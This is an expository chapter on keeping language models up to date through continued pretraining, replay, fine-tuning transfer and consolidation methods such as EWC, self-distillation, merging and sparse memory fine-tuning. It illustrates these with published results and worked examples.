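A maintainer can write Northwind's change of chief executive as a question and an answer, but most of a year's changes don't fit that format. Programming libraries drop old functions, courts reinterpret laws, and people start using new words. To teach the model all of this, a developer has to train it on a large sample of recent text, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining.

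### Starting again or carrying on

Retraining from scratch starts with random weights and uses a corpus that includes the new text. Continued pretraining trains the existing weights further on the new text, usually with some old text mixed in.

Refreshing a model can take far fewer tokens than training one from scratch. NVIDIA planned a run of 20 trillion tokens for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) refreshed Llama 3.1 8B with 6 billion tokens of newer web text, about 1/2,500 of the 15 trillion or so tokens Meta originally trained it on.

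Retraining still has advantages. It lets the developer change the model's architecture or the rules for cutting text into tokens, and leave out documents the old model learned from. It also avoids catastrophic forgetting, the main risk of continued pretraining.

### Why the learning rate goes up and down again

The learning rate is the step size η in the update −η∇L_new. Large steps make fast progress early in training, but each step is computed from a small batch of text, so noise keeps the weights fluctuating. Developers therefore shrink the steps towards the end, which averages out the noise and lets the loss settle. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA raised the rate to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 200 billion tokens, held it there, and lowered it over the final 5 trillion.

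A model finishes training at a low learning rate. If training resumes at that rate, the weights hardly change and the model learns little. The developer has to raise the rate again (re-warming), then lower it so that the weights settle a second time. The increase is gradual so that the first unfamiliar batches don't change the weights too much.

### Replay

Replay means mixing old training text into the update. If a share α of the text is new, the average step becomes −η(α∇L_new + (1 − α)∇L_old). When the new-text term would move the weights in a direction that damages an old skill, the old-text term counteracts that movement.

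The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) credits Ibrahim and colleagues with the basic recipe of re-warming plus a small amount of replay. Their models, with 405 million and 10 billion weights, learned from new text while hardly getting worse on the old.

Each replayed token takes the place of a new one, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that too much replay limits what a model can learn. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that replay also requires the developer to keep the old text, which may raise privacy problems. Developers can avoid keeping it by having the model generate its own practice text. To make better use of limited replay, *When to Review* (2026) applies spaced repetition, a human study method, and schedules reviews for each example separately, because a model forgets some examples much faster than others.

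### TiC-LM: eleven years of monthly updates

An update method that works once or twice might fail after a hundred updates. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested this with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took the 114 crawls released between May 2013 and July 2024, filtered the English text, and trained models of 1 and 3 billion weights on it in chronological order. They first trained each model on 110 billion tokens from the May 2013 crawl, then split the remaining tokens equally among the other 113 months. The larger runs totalled 440 billion tokens, or (440 − 110) / 113 ≈ 2.9 billion for each of those months. To keep the test realistic, they tuned their settings on the first ten months only.

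For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data up to May 2013, January of each odd year from 2015 to 2023, and July 2024. The first was trained on 110 billion tokens, the last on 220 billion, and all seven on a total of 1.16 trillion. The continual run used 440 billion tokens, so it needed about 2.6 times less compute than the seven combined (1,160 / 440).

Li and colleagues measured the average −log p that each model gave to the tokens of web pages it had not trained on, then subtracted the figure for the July 2024 retrained model on the same pages. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.05 means about 5% more perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). They averaged the results separately for the month a model had just learned and for all earlier months. The models with 3 billion weights scored:

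| Method | Total tokens | Earlier months | Newest month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new text, half replay | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Half replay, with a falling peak learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| The same recipe with smaller updates | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 |
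| Seven retrained models | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Without replay, the models learned each new month best and forgot the most. The best overall recipe combined half replay with a learning rate that rises and falls within every month, peaking lower each time. It performed about as well as retraining did on earlier months and better on the newest, mainly because a model retrained every two years spends much of that time out of date. EWC, a penalty on changing important weights, reduced forgetting much less than replay did.

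The best fixed peak learning rate was 10⁻⁴, a thirtieth of the peak in the initial training. In the smaller runs without replay, raising it to 10⁻³ worsened the score on earlier months from 0.072 to 0.197 and also worsened the score on the newest month. Ibrahim and colleagues had recommended returning to roughly the original peak. Li and colleagues suspect the advice differs because their own updates were much smaller and more frequent.

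The 2.6-fold saving depends on how often a developer needs an up-to-date model. Most of the 1.16 trillion tokens went into training models that later ones replaced, and the last retrained model took only 220 billion. A developer who needed just one model, in July 2024, would therefore have used fewer tokens by training it from scratch. For a developer who always needs a current model, the saving is much larger than 2.6-fold, because retraining every month on the same schedule would have taken almost 19 trillion tokens.

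By the end, the best continual model had also seen twice as many tokens as the last retrained one. When Li and colleagues matched the token counts, the continual models still performed worse, as the 220-billion row shows. So continual training gained less from each token, but it let every update build on the training already done.

On 22 general tasks, the best recipe's final model scored 49.3 and the last retrained model scored 50.6. The model trained only on May 2013 data scored 48.5, so these tasks are a poor test of whether a model is up to date.

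### How much of each update should be new?

Li and colleagues' replay rule gives a share α of the monthly budget B to the new month and divides the rest equally among the earlier ones. In month t, each earlier month gets (1 − α)B / (t − 1) tokens. For month 100, with B = 2.92 billion, the two main choices of α work out as follows:

| | α = 1/2 | α = 1/100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New month | 1.46 billion | 29 million |
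| Each of the 99 earlier months | 15 million | 29 million |

Setting α = 1/t gives every month the same amount of text, even though the model has already trained on the 99 earlier months, some of them many times, and has never seen the new one. Raising α from 1/100 to 1/2 gives the new month fifty times as much text and only halves what each earlier month receives. In the main results, without the falling peak, this change improved the score for the newest month from 0.044 to 0.007 and worsened the score for earlier months only from 0.001 to 0.007.

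### Subjects that age at different speeds

Replay's value depended heavily on the subject. Li and colleagues also tested the models on the documentation of two programming libraries, PyTorch and NumPy, and on accepted answers from two question-and-answer sites. These are the scores on the material closest in date to each model's latest training data, again for 3 billion weights and 440 billion tokens:

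| Subject | New text only | Half replay | Equal shares | Retrained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow (programming) | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics Stack Exchange | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |

The oldest crawls contain nothing about PyTorch, which came out in 2016, so replaying them uses up tokens that could have gone to relevant pages. NumPy dates from 1995, and the early crawls covered it most heavily, so models trained without replay got better at it until 2016 and then gradually got worse. The early crawls were also the most useful for mathematics, because good answers from 2014 usually still hold.

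No single schedule suits all four subjects. Monthly updates without replay were best for PyTorch, while for NumPy even the best continual recipe did worse than models retrained every two years. This evidence on timing is indirect, because the retrained models differed from the continually updated ones in more than their update interval. A developer has only one set of weights to refresh, so must compromise. Li and colleagues suggest making new text about half of each update, or slightly more. They also see a role for retrieval in covering information that changes faster than the refresh cycle. For example, the model could rely on its weights for NumPy and algebra and retrieve the latest PyTorch release notes.

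Replay has another drawback that average loss doesn't reveal. Old pages list Ana Ruiz as Northwind's chief executive and new ones list Tom Okafor, so a model trained on both has to learn which is current. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) addresses this by keeping each person's recent records in date order during training and shuffling only the older ones. After a short stage of this training, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Some of that gain must come from training on the records at all, whatever their order. There is better evidence for ordering from a later test in which new facts replaced old ones. A model trained on the same records in shuffled order needed 1.8 times as many steps to learn the new facts as the model trained in date order.

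### Do refreshed models answer questions better?

*TiC-LM* relies on loss because Li and colleagues' models were too weak at answering questions for the results to be informative. Öncel and colleagues continued training six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on web pages crawled after the models' cutoffs, then tested them on true/false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news.

Five of the six models improved on events after their cutoff. Across all six, the average gain was 0.043 in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each answer option equal weight. The largest gain was 0.09, for OLMo 2 7B. Five also improved on events before the cutoff, although Öncel and colleagues added no replay. Average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of the original. The most heavily trained models tended to gain least, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only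 six models in three families.

Overlap between successive web crawls may help reconcile this with the heavy forgetting in *TiC-LM*. Only 30–40% of the addresses in Öncel and colleagues' crawls were new, so much of the "new" text was in effect old. *TiC-LM*'s crawls overlapped too, which shows in its Wikipedia test, where models often did best on a given month's facts years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay. Later crawls seem to repeat old pages' facts but not their style and formatting. When Li and colleagues removed pages that repeated earlier months' content, NumPy scores got worse. Öncel and colleagues go too far in treating catastrophic forgetting as a problem only for data without overlap, since they tested one refresh per model, whereas *TiC-LM* ran 113.

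Even where their averages were stable, many individual answers changed. On true/false questions about events after the cutoff, 25.3% of OLMo 2 7B's answers went from wrong to right and 13.1% went from right to wrong. Across all their runs, Öncel and colleagues estimate that a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained. Some of this must reflect guessing, because a model that knows nothing about a true/false question can switch from right to wrong without forgetting anything.

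Their practical findings favour small, frequent refreshes:

- For two of three models tested, 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered text worked as well as 40 billion tokens of lower quality.
- In the two models they checked, performance levelled off within the first third of training.
- For Gemma 3 1B, a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ was best for factual recall. At ten times that rate, general test scores were still rising but recall had collapsed.
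- LoRA with a rank of at least 128 roughly matched full training. It saved memory but not time, and it left the original weights intact, so a developer could undo the refresh.

Larger models can go through the same procedure. *OptiMer* (2026) continued training Gemma 3 27B on a billion tokens at a time, using eight GPUs and a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. But this training added languages and skills, such as Japanese and mathematics, rather than a year's news.

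### Post-training after a refresh

Training an instruction-tuned model on raw web text rewards it for continuing web pages, and it can lose the ability to follow instructions as a result (*IKnow*, 2025). The usual solution is to train the base model (the version before post-training) on the newer data, then repeat the post-training.

Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't wipe out the new knowledge. Öncel and colleagues put original and refreshed versions of OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B through the same fine-tuning, and the refreshed versions kept their advantage. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies increased the advantage for OLMo and slightly reduced it for Llama.

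Post-training a large model is expensive, so Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried copying it across. They subtract the old base model's weights from those of the old assistant, which leaves the changes that post-training made, Δ = m′_old − m_old. They then add Δ to the new base, m_new, without any training. Here are the results, in per cent, of moving post-training from Llama 3.0 8B to Llama 3.1 8B:

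| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| 3.1 base + Δ from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| 3.0 assistant | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| 3.1 assistant | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

The addition turned a base model into an assistant about as good as the old one, but well short of Meta's own 3.1 assistant in maths and general knowledge. A maintainer who wants the same assistant on a newer base only needs to match the old one. None of the tests covers refusals, so a developer would have to check separately whether safety training carried over.

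The two base models also need to be close together. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on maths problems and transferred the resulting weight changes between them. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. With changes from a checkpoint 6,000 steps earlier, it scored 77.1%, slightly better than the 75.5% from fine-tuning it directly. With changes from a very early checkpoint, its score fell to 19.6%.

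Transfer is easier when each new base is close to the last, which is another reason to refresh often. Transferring to a model retrained from new random weights is much harder, because its neurons may do similar jobs in a completely different order. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proposes realigning the weights before the transfer to address this. A developer can also start a shorter round of post-training from the transferred model, which Lin and colleagues found faster and more accurate than starting from the new base alone.

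### What developers disclose

OpenAI appears to have retrained from scratch for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in the EU on 3 September 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. The summary reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, from web crawls between about March 2013 and May 2026, with some data collected as late as 6 August.

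Yet OpenAI's developer page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April. A published cutoff can therefore be earlier than the newest training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* separates the two dates, defining a "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, although Anthropic trained the model on data up to July 2025. Some lag is to be expected, because people keep writing online about a month's events for years.

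A new version number doesn't guarantee newer knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have a January 2026 cutoff. Fable 5.1, released less than three months after Fable 5, moved the cutoff to June, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same month for its successor, Fable 5.2. Releases with the same cutoff might share a base model, but Anthropic describes the pretraining of Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in identical general terms, which fit either updating an existing model or training a new one from scratch.

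EU rules may eventually make refreshes easier to see. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that trains a model further on new data must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the content materially. But the summaries can be vague. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticizes Anthropic's statement that "some data was collected up to" a given date. OpenAI's August date for GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness, since "some data" could mean a handful of documents or a large part of the corpus.

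## Consolidation: limiting what an update overwrites

Replay needs old training text, which many maintainers don't have. A company that adapts Llama, for instance, has never seen most of the text Meta trained it on. Consolidation methods try to limit what an update overwrites by penalising changes to the model, training it on its own outputs, or confining the update to a small part of the weights.

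### Why shared weights cause forgetting

Even a model with two weights can forget what it learned earlier. Suppose it takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs w₁a + w₂b. Earlier training left both weights at 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. The developer now wants the input (1, 0) to give 3. Because b is zero, the gradient for w₂ is also zero, so training changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The old input then gives 4 instead of 2.

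The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would get both inputs right. Training on the new example alone never reaches them, because w₂ has no effect on that example and training leaves it unchanged. Training on both examples together, as in replay, finds these weights.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) points out that many different settings of a network's weights perform equally well on the same task. There is probably a setting that handles the new task and lies close to the one that handled the old task, but nothing in ordinary training steers the weights toward it. Large networks leave more room for such solutions.

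"Consolidation" is a term from memory research for the processes that make memories stable. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way for months while the mouse learns other things. Neuroscientists call this synaptic consolidation. If researchers selectively erase the strengthened connections, the mouse loses the skill. In system-level consolidation, one memory system records experiences and replays them to another. Replaying old training text resembles the system-level process, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed their method to imitate the synaptic one.

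### Penalising changes to important weights

Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ\*_A,ᵢ)²

- θ is the whole set of weights, and θᵢ is one of them.
- L_B is the loss on the new task, B.
- θ\*_A,ᵢ is the value that weight i had after training on the old task, A.
- Fᵢ measures how important weight i is to task A.
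- λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, and more important weights have stiffer springs. To estimate Fᵢ, the software runs the old model on examples from task A and averages the square of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to weight i. A weight gets a large Fᵢ if changing it slightly would greatly alter the model's probabilities. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

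Using only the diagonal leaves out how weights interact, as the two-weight model shows. Both weights matter equally to the old answer, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, training settles at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The old input now gives 3 instead of 2, and the new one gives 2 instead of 3. EWC misses the perfect solution because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, even though lowering w₂ would cancel the effect of raising w₁ on the old answer. The full matrix contains that information, but for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 64 quintillion entries.

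Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits. For each task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order. With plain training, the network forgot earlier tasks as it learned later ones. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but left the network little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in a row, and its error rate rose only modestly. The researchers also trained agents on ten Atari games, counting human-level play as one point per game. Without EWC, the total stayed below one point, while agents with EWC learned to play several games.

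These successes haven't carried over well to refreshing language models, as EWC's weak results in *TiC-LM* showed. A developer can sample an Atari game thoroughly because the task is narrow. The "old task" of a language model includes nearly everything it can do, but the estimate of Fᵢ covers only the examples used to compute it.

### Penalising changes to outputs

A developer may not care which weights change if the model's answers stay the same. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, built this idea into a method for image classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label. It works as follows:

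1. The original network classifies the new task's images using its old labels, and the software records the probabilities. For example, it might record how strongly a photograph of a finch resembles each of the 365 kinds of scene that the network already knows.
2. The developer adds output units for the new labels, such as bird species, and trains those units while the rest of the network stays fixed.
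3. The developer then trains the whole network to give the correct new labels while reproducing the recorded probabilities for the old ones.

Apart from a standard term that keeps weights small, the loss is

L = L_new + λₒ L_old, with L_old = −Σᵢ y′ᵢ log ŷ′ᵢ

where y′ᵢ is the recorded probability of old label i, ŷ′ᵢ is its current probability, and λₒ (usually 1) balances the two goals. The primes mark a small adjustment. The software takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to sum to one, so that unlikely labels count for more.

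Learning without Forgetting doesn't require the old images. When Li and Hoiem added bird species to a scene classifier, accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning, 3.8 with Learning without Forgetting, and 1.5 with training on both sets of images together, which requires the old data. Learning without Forgetting also did better than penalizing changes to all the shared weights equally. Li and Hoiem explain that many small changes to weights can add up to a large change in the output.

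Its weakness is that it checks the old outputs only on new images, which may reveal little about how the network tells the old categories apart. When the new task was recognising handwritten digits, accuracy on everyday objects fell by 7.3 points, compared with about 10 for fine-tuning.

This problem is easier to avoid with language models because prompts are easy to collect. A maintainer who adds news about Northwind can also record the current model's replies to questions about law, cookery and chemistry, and penalise changes to those replies. This requires only a varied set of prompts and a copy of the old model.

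### Two correct updates at different distances

The usual measure of how far a language model's outputs have moved is KL divergence. For one prompt it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log (p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the old model's probability of reply y, q(y) is the new model's, and the sum runs over all possible replies. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It becomes large when the new model rarely gives replies that the old one gave often. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

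Two updates can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in KL divergence. Suppose the answer to a maths question is one half, and the grader accepts both "1/2" and "0.5":

| | "1/2" | "0.5" | Wrong answers | Correct in total | KL from old model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Update X | 72% | 24% | 4% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Update Y | 4% | 92% | 4% | 96% | 1.64 |

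For simplicity, the table treats all wrong answers as one reply. For update Y, almost all of the total comes from the first reply, which contributes 0.6 × log(0.60/0.04) ≈ 1.62. The old model usually wrote "1/2" and the new one rarely does, but this change did not improve accuracy.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions that all write "0.5" would produce something like update Y. Reinforcement learning tends towards update X, because the model writes its own training answers (called on-policy data) and the grader rewards both correct forms. In the ideal case, training removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones in their old proportions, here 75% to 25%. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that this distribution is the closest to the original of all those with no wrong answers, though the proof measures KL in the opposite direction, KL(q‖p). The paper also proves that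 a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution, under mathematical conditions that real neural networks don't fully meet.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether updates like X also do less damage to unrelated abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each subject they compared dozens of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs with different settings. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions. As the new skill improved, these scores hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell with fine-tuning, most sharply in the maths runs.

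To find out why, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many solutions were equally good. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

The KL divergence between the old and new networks on the digit images predicted how much the network forgot about the clothing images. A single curve fitted both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved gave an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58. Weighting the changes by Fisher information, as EWC does, gave 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence gave an R² of 0.71.

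This correlation could arise if reinforcement learning protected old abilities for some other reason and happened to keep KL low. The researchers therefore ran what they call an oracle test. For each digit image, they calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs, then used ordinary fine-tuning to teach it those labels. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so in this small setting, the choice of target answers mattered more than the training algorithm. The test would be very hard to repeat with a language model because nobody can list every correct reply to a prompt.

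If the relationship holds more widely, a developer could estimate the damage to old abilities from new-task prompts alone, while training is still running. But Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why the relationship exists. The network could have changed a lot in how it labels digits without changing how it classifies shoes.

### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about reinforcement learning but not about KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three subjects (following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown), then tested them on the other two, as well as on competition maths and two sets of safety prompts. Here are the results for the larger models, in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved on the other tests.

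| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain on new task | Fine-tuning: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
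| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

They also measured KL divergence in two smaller models, where its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. Squaring this gives an R² of 0.27, far below 0.71.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from pooling all three tasks in one correlation. KL for a whole reply adds up over its tokens, so its size can differ greatly between tasks. Fine-tuning on Countdown produced values of about 800 to 1,250 nats, compared with 3 to 48 for general knowledge, although both did serious damage. When calculated for each task from the paper's figures, the correlation is about 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two, though each correlation rests on only six runs.

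Even so, most of that agreement comes from the large gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The study included two kinds of fine-tuning, one on answers from a larger model and one on correct answers the model had written before training. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the larger KL divergence forgot less. A developer could therefore use KL to spot an update that has moved the model much too far, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing between two similar fine-tuning runs.

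Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it, and took less computation than generating them at every step, as reinforcement learning does. One plausible reason is that repeated training on fixed answers pushes the model towards their exact wording, even if it wrote them itself. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most of their comparisons.

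### A small model of forgetting

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, offer a theory of why training on new examples alone can be so destructive. They treat the model as a mixture that produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour with probability 1 − β. In the simplest case, the two behaviours never overlap and the model already performs both perfectly. The loss on new examples is then

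log (1 / (1 − β))

At β = 0.5 this loss is 0.69, and at β = 0.1 it is 0.11. It reaches its minimum of zero only when β is zero, so the model minimises it by abandoning the old behaviour, even though it had nothing left to learn about the new one. If a share λ of the training examples shows old behaviour, the best value of β becomes λ, which explains why replay helps preserve that behaviour.

They model reinforcement learning as matching a target that keeps a share α of the old behaviour. The loss becomes

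β log(β/α) + (1 − β) log((1 − β)/(1 − α))

which is lowest at β = α. The old behaviour survives, but partly because the target already includes it. The theory also leaves out prompts, which in practice tell a model which behaviour is wanted. Learning to write poems needn't make a model answer tax questions in verse. Collapse of this kind should be most likely when old and new behaviours compete to answer similar prompts.

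### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. For many updates, a developer has only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn such examples into on-policy training by using the same model as both student and teacher. To teach it about Northwind, the procedure would be:

1. The student gets the question "Who runs Northwind?" and writes a reply.
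2. The teacher, a copy of the model, gets the question together with a demonstration answer that names Tom Okafor.
3. At each token of the student's reply, the software compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights then follow the student's slowly, as a running average.

After training, the model should answer correctly without the demonstration. The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, so the teacher's answers are those this particular model would give if it had learned what the demonstration contains.

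The researchers tested this on problems that require choosing the right software tool. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when given demonstrations. The teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. In a longer experiment, one model learned three skills in sequence by self-distillation and kept each as it learned the next. With fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began.

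In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with SDPO, a close relative whose teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. They trained a model on maths, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO learned faster at first. With a frozen teacher, it raised the score on a maths competition from 33% to 56%, while reinforcement learning reached 45%. But by the end of the sequence, its maths score had fallen back to 34%, and its tool-use score had dropped from 49% before training to 10%. In a version whose teacher followed the student more quickly, scores fell to nearly zero after the third subject. The model trained with reinforcement learning ended above the original model in every category.

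The "1/2" and "0.5" example suggests why. A teacher that has just read a solution containing "0.5" will favour "0.5", and the student learns that preference along with the maths. The same can happen with formatting, phrasing and needless self-checks, at every token of a reply. Wang and colleagues prove that a teacher's target can never be closer to the original model than the closest target with the same success rate, and that it is usually further away. Their conclusion that the extra distance causes extra forgetting relies on the KL relationship that Chen and colleagues found unreliable.

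The two papers conflict less than they seem to, since they used different teachers, tasks and numbers of stages. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan found that, in their theoretical model, self-distillation keeps old behaviour if the demonstrations are strong enough. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that the original method treats the teacher as the complete target, which favours new learning as much as possible. It adds a setting that controls how much of the teacher's information the target contains.

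How the teacher changes over time also matters. In Wang and colleagues' maths experiments, a fast-moving teacher gave an average score of 65.3% across five tests. Updating the teacher by a similar amount but only every ten steps raised the average to 71.8%.

Scores fell most on tests moderately similar to the training subject, and mostly improved on tests that were very similar or very different. For example, training on maths lowered scores on graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. A maintainer who adds a new skill should therefore test related but distinct skills with particular care.

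### Merging after the update

A developer can also train freely and undo part of the change afterwards. If W₀ is a weight matrix before the update and W₁ the same matrix after it, linear merging gives

W = W₀ + s(W₁ − W₀)

where s = 1 keeps the whole update and s = 0 discards it. A second version, spectral merging, first reduces the change W₁ − W₀ to its strongest patterns. Wang and colleagues kept 16 of these per matrix, which gives the change the same form as a rank-16 LoRA correction. They applied both methods at s = 0.5 to the model they had trained on maths with SDPO:

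| | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Logic puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32.7% | 62.9% | 81.6% |
| After training | 56.4% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| After spectral merging | 50.2% | 61.6% | 79.4% |

Spectral merging kept about three-quarters of the gain in maths and recovered roughly two-thirds of each loss. Linear merging recovered more of the science loss (62.3%) but less of the logic loss (76.4%). Neither method needed old data or further training.

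Merging suits LoRA especially well because LoRA stores the change separately as BA. A maintainer can train the correction, test it at several strengths and merge only the best version into the weights. Repeated merging remained effective over Thede and colleagues' half a million edits, but Wang and colleagues' result covers only one merge after one subject.

Facts may be harder to merge than skills. Someone who learns half of a maths course can still solve some problems, but halving an update about Northwind could leave the old answer, Ana Ruiz, more probable than the new one, Tom Okafor. After merging, a maintainer would have to retest the model on each important fact.

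### Sparse memory fine-tuning

The methods so far let an update change every weight, or every weight that LoRA adapts. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) instead used a model that draws on only a small part of a large memory for each piece of text.

Their model has 1.3 billion weights. In one of its 22 layers, a memory layer replaces the usual feed-forward part. This memory has a million slots, each with a key and a value learned in training. For each token, the memory layer computes four queries, finds the 32 keys that best match each query, and combines the corresponding values.

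Training only the slots that a new fact uses isn't selective enough, since some of them help with grammar or other general knowledge. The method therefore looks for slots that the new fact uses unusually often:

1. Before any updates, the software runs the model on 1,000 batches of ordinary web text and records which slots each batch uses.
2. It then runs the model on a batch of new material, such as 64 rewordings of one fact, and counts how often each slot comes up.
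3. It gives each slot a score equal to its share of all the uses in the new batch, multiplied by log((1,000 + 1) / (n + 1)), where n is the number of web-text batches that used the slot.
4. It trains the values in the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. For single facts, 500 slots were enough.

Search engines use the same formula, called TF-IDF, to find the words that best characterise a document. Suppose one slot accounts for 1% of uses in the new batch but appears in 999 of the 1,000 web-text batches. Its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/1,000), or about 0.00001. Another slot accounts for 0.2% of uses but appears in only nine web-text batches, so it scores 0.002 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.009. The second slot scores roughly 900 times higher, so training changes it and leaves the first unchanged.

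Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on a different set of factual questions, Natural Questions. Its score on that test fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. These percentages are relative to low starting scores. The ordinary model appears to have started at about 0.14 out of 1, so an 89% fall is a loss of about 0.12.

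The comparison also used different optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. Each method used the one that suited it best. Sparse memory fine-tuning still forgot less when all three methods used the same optimizer, so the difference in optimizers doesn't explain the result. Switching the other methods to the simpler optimizer made them forget less but also learn less.

The choice of background text determines what the method protects. When Lin and colleagues replaced the web text with the trivia questions themselves, the model learned almost as well but forgot significantly more. A developer could presumably protect a particular ability by adding examples of it to the background text.

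Most deployed models have no memory layer, so a developer would have to add one. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, by replacing the feed-forward parts of three layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new parts on general conversations until it recovered before teaching it new facts.

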